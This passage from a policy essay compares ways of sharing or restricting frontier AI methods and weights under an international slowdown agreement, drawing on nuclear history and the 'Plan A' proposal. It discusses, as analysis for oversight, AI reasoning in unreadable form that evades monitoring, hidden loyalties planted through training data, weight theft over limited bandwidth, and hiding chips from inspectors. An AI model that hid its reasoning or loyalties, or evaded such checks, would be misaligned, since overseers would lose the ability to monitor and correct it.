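Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 to continue full cooperation after the war, but Roosevelt died the following April. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off Britain and Canada along with every other country. While the bill was before Congress, the discovery that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, had spied for the Soviet Union made sharing even less popular.

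In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. A year later Britain gave up its right to be consulted on American use of nuclear weapons, in return for a limited exchange of information that brought it little. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. It tested a hydrogen bomb in late 1957, just after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made the United States more willing to share knowledge. In July 1958 Congress allowed the exchange of weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own weapons. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed an agreement the next day.

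The cutoff therefore didn't keep Britain from getting the bomb. The British spent scarce money repeating American work, and the United States lost the help of experienced British scientists and much of the British government's trust. Exclusion probably slowed Britain somewhat, though postwar poverty must explain part of the delay. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos already knew much of what they needed, and any country whose researchers had worked at a frontier laboratory before the restraint began would have the same advantage.

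Britain's exclusion did limit what Soviet spies could learn. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to lead theoretical physics at its new atomic research centre. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was also a Soviet agent, became a secretary of the committee that managed atomic cooperation between the allies. Both would presumably have seen more American work under a full exchange. Talks on restoring the exchange were making progress when Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and his arrest ended them.

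The condition Congress set in 1958 is a bad model because it rewarded the weapons programs the 1946 law was meant to discourage. France, which had not yet tested a weapon, received nothing comparable and carried out its first test in February 1960. The condition didn't cause France's program, which was already under way by 1958, but it gave France no reason to stop.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

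A better model is to reward countries for not building dangerous technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for that purpose.

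Peaceful and military nuclear technology overlap. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and Iran has long cited Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to defend its enrichment program. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main supplier countries responded by restricting sales of the most sensitive equipment, even to members, and many developing countries regard this as a breach of the treaty's promise to share peaceful technology. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their general ban on nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspections, which gave it much of the reward for membership without requiring it to join.

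Offering training methods as a reward could also backfire. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that had received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programs. Some of those countries may have sought the assistance because they already wanted weapons, but the finding is still a reason for caution.

An AI agreement could instead promise the use of models. A hospital can use a hosted model to help read scans without learning how to train it. Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar promise about peaceful nuclear explosions, which people then hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. Members would have received the explosion as a service, without the device, and the service was to be offered without discrimination and at a price that excluded the cost of research. Such explosions proved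 impractical and nobody used the clause, but its conditions on discrimination and price would suit hosted AI.

Shared computing would give a country more control by letting it run its own software and train permitted models on chips in a monitored facility, perhaps on its own territory. But inspectors would see more of its work than it might like, and the country would still need people who could train a model.

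The parties could also give members the weights of older models, which a host cannot switch off. Any recipient might leak them, so the parties should share only weights that they could tolerate ending up in a covert program. If dozens of governments receive a model, the parties may as well assume it is public. The weights would keep their value much longer under a halt than if the parties kept improving their models in secret.

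### What MIRI's draft offers other states

MIRI's draft relies partly on the benefit every state would get if nobody builds a superintelligence before it is safe. Scher and colleagues expect other governments to join once they understand the danger. In return, those governments would get security and access to the parties' computing clusters, and all members would keep using current AI.

The draft gives most states little say. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add states with significant power or special leverage over AI development. The council would stay small so that few governments had to agree on changes. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could use their place in the chip supply chain to ask for seats. Brazil or Kenya would have much less to bargain with, even though they would be bound by limits that the United States and China could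 change.

The draft is fairer in one respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The draft's ceiling on new training runs would bind the United States and China too. But American and Chinese companies would keep the strongest models they had trained before the ceiling took effect, and other countries would have to rent those models or use older ones.

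The agreement would also restrict national AI projects. Switzerland trained its open model Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the draft's ceiling, so Switzerland could keep Apertus but not train a successor on the same scale. Countries would have more room to adapt existing models. For example, further training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of Swahili text would take about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the draft's limit on post-training. For most countries, then, continued access to good weights would matter more than permission to train from scratch.

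### Who depends on open weights

Many governments now want "sovereign AI". Definitions vary, but the term generally means being able to run and adapt AI without a foreign company's permission. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that 50 of these projects are language models, 40 of which disclose how they were built. Seventeen developers trained from scratch, 19 started from another developer's open weights, and four did both.

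The governments that use other developers' weights depend on very few suppliers. Chavez counts 36 uses, with some projects using several models. Meta's Llama accounts for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Alibaba's Qwen for five. American companies supplied the models for nearly two-thirds of the uses. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile all built on Llama.

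More government projects are using Qwen. Only one did before 2025, and one more adopted it in each quarter of that year. Two of those four were in Thailand, one was in Uganda, and one was K2-Think, a flagship model from the United Arab Emirates. Chavez calculates that Chinese models could account for about a quarter of new government projects by the end of 2027 if this pace continued, although four projects are weak evidence of a trend. Counting only government projects also understates the use of Chinese models by businesses and individuals. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites nearly one billion downloads for the Qwen family.

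These countries choose open weights because they can run the models on their own machines, adapt them to local languages and often pay less, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Ukraine explained in a Tony Blair Institute report that it chose Gemma for its national model because sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box".

A country that builds on foreign weights still depends on someone else for the next version. Chatham House considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but warns that they can still create dependence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that Europe would exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) also raises a commercial concern,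 that China gives away the weights and then sells the services around them.

The supply of open models was already becoming less certain in 2026. Meta said that its new Muse Spark model was unsuitable for open release in its current form. In July, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options included barring public release. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri described that month's draft export controls as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judged that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. It added that a cutoff might hurt foreign start-ups and research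 institutions even more than China's own industry.

A joint ban on releasing weights would turn that possibility into policy in both of the main supplier countries at once. Governments could keep every model they had downloaded, so the loss would come gradually as those models became outdated. They would also lose the right to release weights themselves, which 43 of the 50 language model projects that CNAS tracks have done or plan to do. Most of those models are probably too weak to interest a covert program, and a sensible ban would exempt them.

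Some countries might respond by working together. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a possible "third stack" for middle powers, built on open-source models and varied hardware, but it would work only if enough of them agreed on standards and pooled their purchases. If the United States and China stopped releasing weights, such a coalition would have more reason to form but fewer open models to build on. It could become a useful partner to the agreement, or it could publish on a large scale outside it, which is the outcome the parties would least want.

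### Allies and restricted American models in 2026

Allies briefly lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's licence requirement led Anthropic to switch the models off. The requirement applied to a Japanese bank just as it did to a Chinese army laboratory. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by 9 July and attributes them to the models' hacking skills.

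The episode was short, but it gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes the former official Saif Khan, who expected calls for AI sovereignty to push much of the world, "at least on the margin", towards Chinese open-weight models. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Lawfare reports that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open weights so that they could control their own fate. Both companies were selling products, so their statements are weak evidence of how many customers left, but they do suggest that customers wanted assurance of continued access.

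Britain's AI Security Institute can test leading American models, but that doesn't guarantee that British companies or government departments can use them. The main American offer to ordinary foreign customers was a program in which companies sell bundles of chips, software and models with federal support. The Commerce Department opened it to applications in April. CNAS argued at the time that these bundles would need to address fears of American "kill switches". It proposed that the United States sell closed models to trusted markets and offer tested open-weight models to countries that insisted on them. A ban on releasing weights would rule out the open-weight offer, except for models too weak to fall under the ban.

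An earlier American rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Approved companies and low-risk countries had easier access, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The most favoured group consisted of eighteen allies and partners, including France and Germany. It excluded Poland and Portugal, although both belong to NATO and the European Union, and Polish officials complained. According to Gomes, the rule also exempted open weights, so countries outside the favoured group could still download DeepSeek's models. In May 2025, before most of the rule took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

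### Three ways to share

The parties could share everything among themselves, share different things with different members, or let members use models without ever holding the weights.

| | Leak risk | Usefulness to other states | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing among parties | High. A party with a covert program receives every method directly | High for states with chips and researchers, low for the rest | Equal rights, very unequal ability to use them |
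| Tiered sharing | Depends on how many states are in the top group | High for the top group, moderate below it | Poor if the top group is a list of friends, better if any state can qualify |
| Hosted use without weights | Low for methods and weights, though users can still distil | Good for everyday work, poor for deep adaptation or studying the model | Equal terms are possible, but hosts keep the power to refuse |

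Full sharing would give a cheating party new methods almost immediately, instead of after the delay before they leak. It would also do little for a country without a large computing cluster, which could not run a training method even with a perfect description of it.

Tiered sharing can set access by country or by model. Beijing seems to be tiering by model. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging approach in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also favours graded release of open-weight models according to their safety. Tiering by model avoids insulting any ally, and it fits a ban on releasing frontier weights, since a weak model does little harm wherever it is used.

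The parties would still have to decide which countries could have access to anything they did not publish. The 2025 American rule and the 1958 law suggest that they should write down the conditions for access and choose ones that reward restraint. For example, they could let any state run restricted weights in a monitored facility if it accepted inspections, secured its data centres to an agreed standard and had no frontier program of its own. The state would probably also have to accept foreign guards or sealed equipment around the weights, which many governments would find humiliating.

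Hosted use leaks the least and could reach the most people. Both superpowers have reason to favour it because their companies keep the revenue. China's October draft already exempts it, and AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies running their own computing centres abroad would get simplified licences. The hosted model could also be much better than any model its users could download.

The weakness of hosted access is that a host can refuse service overnight, as events in June 2026 showed. The host may also be able to read its customers' requests. Confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the cloud company that processes it, would help with this, and at least two American providers already offer it in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa. CNAS notes that it costs more than some markets can afford and suggests subsidies. Putting the servers in the customer's own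 country is not always safer. Iranian strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where local rules had limited backups abroad.

The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan as a partial safeguard for members in good standing whose supplier cuts them off for political reasons. The parties to an AI agreement could similarly keep a capable model on guarded servers in a neutral country, under the joint technical body's control, and switch it on for any compliant member that lost its service. The model would need to be good enough to run a tax office or a hospital, but not the best available. This would add only one copy of the weights to protect.

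Hosted use for every party, backed by such a reserve, looks like the best starting point. Members could have both American and Chinese services to choose from, so a dispute with one government would not cut off all their access. They could also keep adapting the open models they already have. This would satisfy a government that mainly wants cheap and reliable AI, but the parties would also have to offer a share in running the agreement to the few countries that want to build their own frontier models.

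## The case for open research inside an agreement

The parties could let everyone see frontier methods instead of deciding which states and researchers may see them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommended this in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the agreement Plan A.

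Under Plan A, companies would keep developing stronger models below a ceiling on capabilities that the two governments would raise together. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen, who wants the change to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says the first principle of such a deal is buying time and the second is total research transparency. MIRI's draft would ban much of the research that Plan A would publish. A secrecy rule is the closer alternative to Plan A because it would also let the parties keep making progress.

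### What the plan opens and what it seals

Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, frontier laboratories would publish nearly all their code, algorithms, experiments and training runs at once. Weights, much of the training data and a few other details would go into a sealed database that nobody, including the laboratories' own staff, could read directly.

Companies would train new models only in research data centres. Several companies would share each centre, though each would still own its machines. American and Chinese auditors would check that the logs were complete. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's researchers. They could also ask an AI to search the logs and write a report. Whatever left the centre would go into a free public record. Separate data centres would run approved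 models for customers, whose ordinary conversations could stay private.

To protect the weights, the plan limits all data leaving a research campus to about one megabyte a second of bandwidth, which would be auctioned. A thief with the whole connection could copy out a two-terabyte model in 23 days. The essayist Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that stealing weights over the network would take decades. For a model of that size, this is true only if the thief has to disguise the weights as something else and can use very little of the traffic. The theft would take six years using 1% of the bandwidth and 63 years using 0.1%. The limit therefore works only if somebody can spot hidden data in the public record. It is not meant to prevent methods from leaving the campus and would not do so.

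The supplement compares this design with three others. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors work inside a guarded site and release redacted reports. "Algorithmic security" is stricter, because the people inside may not leave or send anything out except finished models. The last option is to stop large-scale research altogether. For the designs that allow research, the team and one of its members have guessed how much would escape:

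| Design | Progress in methods and data that leaks | All AI progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | None |

The first column is the team's estimate, which it calls very rough and would like security experts to replace. The other two columns are one co-author's guesses. They assume that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from computation, and that a covert program can get the computation half only by stealing weights. Even under total transparency, a covert program would miss a third of the progress in methods and data, because some of that progress consists of enormous datasets that stay sealed.

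The 47% is probably the most important number here. Researchers who go home from a guarded site remember its methods, and auditors would almost certainly tell their governments what they had seen. If the estimates are right, ordinary secrecy would stop less than a third of the leakage, and the parties could do much better only by confining people to the site. RAND is somewhat more optimistic. It agrees that methods can leak through conversations and visible screens but does not consider the problem intractable, and it warns that leaks could save an adversary years of work. If good security could reduce the 47% to, say, 25%, publishing would give away much more.

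### Who would judge whether a model is safe

Kokotajlo's team accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert programs. Under Plan A, governments would have to decide when to raise the ceiling, which new model designs to ban and how much risk a useful capability justifies. If the research were secret, the only experts with the latest evidence would work for the companies being regulated. Officials could ask rival companies to check one another, which would help, but all of them would still benefit from weaker rules for the industry. If the evidence were public, academics and critics could point out mistakes, and courts could judge whether a regulator had acted reasonably.

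The team gives the example of a model that reasons by passing itself long strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of using words. Such a model might be more capable but harder to monitor. Secrecy gives each company a reason to work on this design in case a rival is doing the same. If research were open, each company could see that its rivals weren't working on it, and any company that succeeded would have to share the result immediately. The two governments could then ban the design and check that everyone complied.

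Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supports total research transparency partly because she has experienced working without it. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR questioned Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and had to show in advance how each question was relevant to that risk. METR could ask whether a company's models reasoned in an unreadable form (all four companies said no), but it couldn't ask for a general description of how the company trained them. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had said. When the group could talk to more people, they raised many points it hadn't considered. Another METR employee spent three weeks on an embedded test and had to avoid giving his own manager any hint of how it was going.

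Cotra argues that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter, so outsiders need to be able to explore and discuss their ideas openly. Openness would also make vague rules easier to enforce. For example, several companies have said they will not put too much training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Regulators would struggle to define "too much" in a rule, but researchers at a competing company would recognise it if they could see the training.

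This is good evidence that evaluators' access is too narrow, and it is more persuasive because full openness would make much of METR's special access unnecessary. It is weaker evidence that the research needs to be public. Several thousand cleared researchers who could talk freely to one another would solve most of the problems Cotra describes, but they might not keep the methods secret for long. If each of 10,000 people had a one in a thousand chance of leaking a method in a given year, a leak that year would be almost certain. A system with enough outside scrutiny to satisfy Cotra might therefore lose most of its secrecy anyway.

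She doesn't expect the full version to happen. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system of outside auditors is more likely, and METR is trying to develop one.

Kokotajlo's team also admits that openness could discourage some safety work. A company might avoid a test that could embarrass it if it couldn't keep the result private. It would also have less reason to pay for safety research that its competitors could use for free. One co-author suggests subsidies, or temporary patents that would let the inventor of a safety method deploy more capable models for a while.

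### Power, and what each country would give up

The team's other main worry is that whoever controls the best AI systems could use them to take or keep political power. If methods were public, companies in many countries could catch up with the leaders, and customers who distrusted one supplier could switch to another. A small lead would also be less likely to become permanent.

Published training records would make it harder to build a model with hidden loyalties, for example to its maker or a ruling party. Under filtered transparency, the auditors might miss these loyalties, or tolerate them because they share the company's politics. Total research transparency wouldn't remove the danger completely, because a developer could plant a loyalty through training data, and much of that data would stay in the sealed database. The public would have to rely on AI systems or monitoring devices to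 search it, and would need some reason to trust those too.

Total research transparency might be easier to negotiate with China than a secrecy rule, because that rule would mainly restrict Chinese laboratories. Under Plan A, the American companies would disclose their secret methods and the Chinese companies would stop releasing weights, so each side would make a visible sacrifice. Alexander thinks China would also welcome an enforced tie in a race it is losing.

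The same feature makes the plan hard to sell in Washington. The team expects the leading companies and much of the executive branch to oppose it. Companies might demand compensation for their intellectual property, and a president would have to explain why the country that was ahead should publish its advantage.

### Growing with chips instead of ideas

Publishing research under the plan seems to make the free-rider problem as bad as it can be, because a covert program can copy a new training method within days. The parties would therefore improve their models mainly by adding computing power, which requires data centres that a covert program can't copy.

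Suppose the parties want the equivalent of 100 times their current training computation. If they get all of it from better methods and publish them, a covert program also becomes 100 times more effective. If they get a factor of 50 from new chips and a factor of two from published methods, the program gains only the factor of two. In the second case, the parties could also use methods that are safer but less efficient.

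The usual design is a fixed cap on computation, which leaves better methods and data as the only ways to make progress, and methods leak most easily. Plan A would instead raise the cap gradually and restrict the methods. Regulators would try to steer research towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of practice tasks for models, software designed together with a particular chip, and methods that work only at very large scale.

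The team also expects openness by itself to slow research, because a company can't profit much from a discovery that its rivals receive on the same day, but this seems overstated. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post of *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that being first would still be an advantage. Chinese companies are some evidence for this, since they publish many of their methods and still compete fiercely. Researchers also like to publish, so an open laboratory may attract better ones. According to a comment in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a co-author conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in methods would have to come from regulation.

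The team's leakage estimates give a rough idea of how much openness would have to slow the parties' research to avoid helping a covert program. Suppose that the program makes no discoveries of its own and receives 67% of the parties' progress in methods under total research transparency, but 47% under filtered transparency. The program does equally well under both if openness makes the parties' methods advance about 30% more slowly, for instance by 2.2x a year instead of 3x. If openness slows them by less than that, the program gains from it. Rules against risky research could apply under either design, so the 30% has to come from openness itself, through weaker incentives and better enforcement. That is possible, but it would be a large effect, and the team no longer relies on it.

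Regulating methods would be difficult in any case. One commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its models subtly smarter. American officials, busy with other complaints, take months to respond, and by then several other companies have copied the technique. The commenter doubted that governments could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two this way, and would rather restrict chips, which are physical objects.

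A sudden breakthrough would be worse than gradual progress. *AI 2040* includes one in its scenario, where researchers see a way to build models that keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice almost immediately and argue in public about whether to allow it. *AI 2040* concedes that the discovery would be a "huge gift" to any covert program. A later ban on the technique would not stop such a program from using it.

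In a reply on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan's forecasting model argues that radical improvements that work with far less computation than the frontier uses have been rare, and sees no reason to expect more of them under Plan A. History mostly supports this, since even the Transformer's advantage seems to have grown with scale. But the argument is less reassuring about the covert program the team has in mind, which would use far more than a few dozen hidden chips.

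### How many chips could a program hide?

In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development, so legal research has about 200 times as much computing power as the covert program. One commenter calculated from this branch that the program would take until about 2044 to build superintelligence, and asked why it needed more than ten years to do what the leading companies had been about to do in one. Team members answered that computing power drives most progress and the program would have very little of it.

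The program would have little computing power compared with the rest of the world, but 500,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. That is more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, so the program could use almost any method that works at the scale of 2025's largest training runs.

The 500,000 figure depends on how well inspectors can find chips. Alexander reports that the team expects the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips, using sales records and because big data centres are hard to hide. The missing 1.5% would be three million H100-equivalents if it were a share of the world's stock, or 500,000 if it were a share of China's stock and China owned a sixth of the world's chips. One co-author, citing the plan's supplement on covert programs, gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese program could divert 0.5% of the world's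 computing power, or a million H100-equivalents.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that superintelligence requires 1,000 times more computation, with the methods available at the start, than a program with 500,000 H100-equivalents can use (an invented figure). The program's chips stay the same and its methods improve each year, mostly because it copies what others publish. It then has to wait:

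| Yearly improvement in the program's methods | With 500,000 H100-equivalents | With 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 17.0 years | 12.6 years |
| 2x | 10.0 years | 7.4 years |
| 3x | 6.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 10x | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Having six times as many chips saves the program 4.4 years if its methods improve by 1.5x a year and 1.6 years if they improve by 3x. For a program with 500,000 chips, improving methods by 3x a year instead of 1.5x saves almost 11 years. Alexander's claim that hidden chips would take more than a decade to become decisive therefore depends more on keeping improvement in methods below about 2x a year than on finding the last chips. That rate is slower than nearly every published estimate of recent progress, although those estimates come from years when research was much less restricted.

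The number of hidden chips is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That was about 3% of the world's stock at the time, twice the share the team expects inspectors to miss. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because the smugglers only had to evade American export controls. Many of the smuggled chips are presumably in ordinary Chinese data centres, and the Chinese government could declare them if it joined an agreement in good faith. If it planned to cheat, it would already have chips that American records don't fully cover.

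Chips also wear out. One commenter believed that most fail after about five years. If so, a covert program that couldn't buy replacements would shrink long before 2044, which would help the parties a great deal. How long chips last is also one of the easier questions to settle. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert programs and remain substantially uncertain.

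Inspection gets harder as the legal stock of chips grows. If that stock grew from 200 million to two billion H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for 99.975% of it to be sure nobody was misusing more than 500,000. They could follow new chips from the factory, which is much easier than tracing old ones, but they would also have to check what each chip was doing.

### Inspecting research that is secret

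Secrecy can make it harder to tell whether a laboratory is cheating. Suppose a laboratory reports that it trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, but the model performs like one that would need 10²⁵ FLOP with the best methods the inspectors know. Either the laboratory used ten times more computation than it declared, or it has found a method that needs only a tenth as much. If every laboratory has to publish its methods, inspectors know which methods exist, and a laboratory with an unexplained advantage has either underreported its computation or failed to publish a method. If laboratories can keep methods secret, a new method is always a plausible and innocent explanation. Inspectors could still check that explanation by reading the code, but to know what level of efficiency was normal, they would have to learn the secrets of every laboratory.

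American planners reached a similar conclusion about nuclear energy in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would carry out its own nuclear research, partly because inspectors who fell behind the science would not recognise a new danger.

Published work is also evidence about where researchers are and what they are doing. Suppose there are 5,000 frontier researchers, 95% of whom publish something in a normal year. If a covert program recruits 50 of them and they stop publishing, investigators have about 300 researchers without publications to look into. Under a secrecy rule, none of the 5,000 publish, so investigators can't use publication records to identify the 50. The program's organizers could have recruits keep publishing minor work, but that would take up the recruits' time, and somebody might notice the drop in quality.

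Under total research transparency, thousands of outsiders could search the logs of monitored data centres for signs of an illegal training run. Someone planning one couldn't predict what analyses the public would try, whereas a small team of overworked auditors might be easier to fool. These searches wouldn't detect a run in a hidden data centre, which produces no public logs.

Inspection exposes secrets that have nothing to do with cheating. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that near-term research and policy changes could make future agreements easier by reducing the costs and security concerns of verification. Publishing AI methods would reduce some of those concerns, because inspectors can't steal what is already public. Weights, customers' data and military uses of AI would remain sensitive, and Harack expects detailed rules for AI in weapons to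 face severe political challenges.

Iraq destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, but it did much of this in secret and couldn't prove it afterwards. It also obstructed UN inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it still had the weapons. Yet Iraq had some reason to fear the inspectors, because American intelligence had used their mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. An AI laboratory that turned inspectors away to protect a training method could likewise be suspected of breaking the agreement.

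Parties might avoid much of this by inspecting only computation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier AI needs so much of it and governments can control the movement or design of chips. A device that measures how much computation a cluster performs doesn't have to reveal the code. This answers the concern well if an agreement only caps the size of training runs. But Plan A would also restrict particular methods, and parties can't enforce a ban on a method they have no way to recognise.

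### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr, who had doubted in 1939 that physicists could keep fission secret, later argued for openness between governments. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the American bomb project. In 1944 he tried to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed before using the bomb, because he expected an arms race if the Soviets found out afterwards. They refused, and in September they agreed to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

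On 9 June 1950, Bohr published an open letter to the United Nations arguing that no country could feel safe under a system of nuclear control unless it knew what scientists and factories elsewhere were doing. Governments would accept that much intrusion from rivals only if every country did, so he called for an open world in which people and information could cross borders freely. He thought openness would also remove some of the suspicion that made countries want the weapons. He had earlier urged the American government to make the offer while it still had something to give.

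The letter had almost no effect. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb the previous August, and the Korean War began 16 days after Bohr wrote. Stalin's government depended on controlling what its citizens knew, so to accept Bohr's proposal it would have had to change far more than its nuclear policy.

Research on nuclear fusion later gave a small test of Bohr's idea. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened much of their work on controlled fusion in 1958. When Soviet physicists reported unusually good results from a machine called a tokamak in 1968, many Western scientists were sceptical. A British team took its own laser to Moscow in 1969, measured the temperature inside the machine and confirmed the claim. Rivals could therefore check one another's science even during the Cold War, but fusion power was decades away and gave neither side an immediate military advantage,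 while frontier AI methods are much more useful to a country that cheats on an agreement.

Plan A is less demanding than Bohr's proposal. It would open one field of research rather than whole societies, and it would control chips physically instead of relying on goodwill. But it has the same political weakness, because the country in the lead has to give up the most. An American president would have to make the offer while the United States was still ahead.

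### If the deal collapses

Alexander calls the agreement's collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly, ahead of hidden chips. He points to New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, which broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. One of Plan A's co-authors cites an estimate from within the team that a slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously decaying in its first ten years. The co-author puts the risk of a covert program overtaking the parties, or forcing them to abandon the slowdown, at about 20%, and considers that outcome roughly 1.3 times as bad as collapse. By these estimates, collapse contributes nearly twice as much danger.

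This supports openness in one way, because it makes less sense to sacrifice good regulation to hold back covert programs if they are the smaller risk. But openness could also make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. A commenter pointed out that it would turn a world in which Anthropic might build superintelligence into one in which dozens of laboratories might. The parties could stop publishing when the agreement ended, but everyone would keep what they had already learned.

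Kokotajlo's team would protect against the consequences of a collapse mainly by ensuring that the new chips would be destroyed. American companies would build their data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada. A commenter noted that Mongolia has only about two gigawatts of electricity, and the team replied that the countries would build new power stations as well. If relations broke down, each country would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller stocks agreed in advance. Without a safeguard like this, the added chips would make much more computing power available for a renewed race.

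Destroying the data centres would limit how many laboratories could use the published methods until the centres were rebuilt. It would do less about open-weight models. The Alignment Forum commenter who expected being first to remain an advantage also objected that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. Because further training takes relatively little computing power, people could apply a published technique to a downloaded model with chips that no agreement had counted. The argument that covert programs lack computing power is a weak reply to this objection.

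Some of the team also see advantages in having many laboratories at the frontier, because it makes a dictatorship by one company or country less likely. This is reasonable if the main danger is that somebody will abuse superintelligence, but if the main danger is that nobody can control it, every additional laboratory is another chance for a fatal mistake.

The most radical critic in the LessWrong discussion would restrict the spread of knowledge by requiring researchers to have security clearances and making it a serious crime to pass on advanced methods. This would slow research drastically, and the critic sees that slowdown as most of the benefit. The critic notes that the Transformer spread because Google published it, and fears that free discussion will eventually produce a method so efficient that limits on data centres no longer matter.

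Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would damage public judgment about AI risks, in addition to the usual harms of limiting speech, but that he was open to them if the political will appeared and someone could reduce the damage. Another commenter raised a problem with the critic's plan to keep Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. The two governments best able to run a large covert program would both learn of any dangerous method, and each could use it without telling the other. The critic answered that any delay would still give people more time to find a solution.

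Secrecy could do more to hold back a third country or a private company than the American or Chinese government. If either government cheats, inspections will probably have given it many of the methods anyway, so publishing adds relatively little. But publishing gives other cheaters nearly everything they would otherwise have had to steal. The team says little about such programs, and one commenter thought nobody except the two governments could hide 100,000 chips. That is less reassuring as methods improve and a program needs fewer chips.

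The value of a delay depends on how people use it. The co-author who compared the risks argues that a five-year slowdown with intensive safety research on relevant models could reduce danger more than a ten-year one that stops at weaker models. During the longer slowdown, researchers might study systems that turn out to have little in common with their successors. Kokotajlo nonetheless calls a full halt a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

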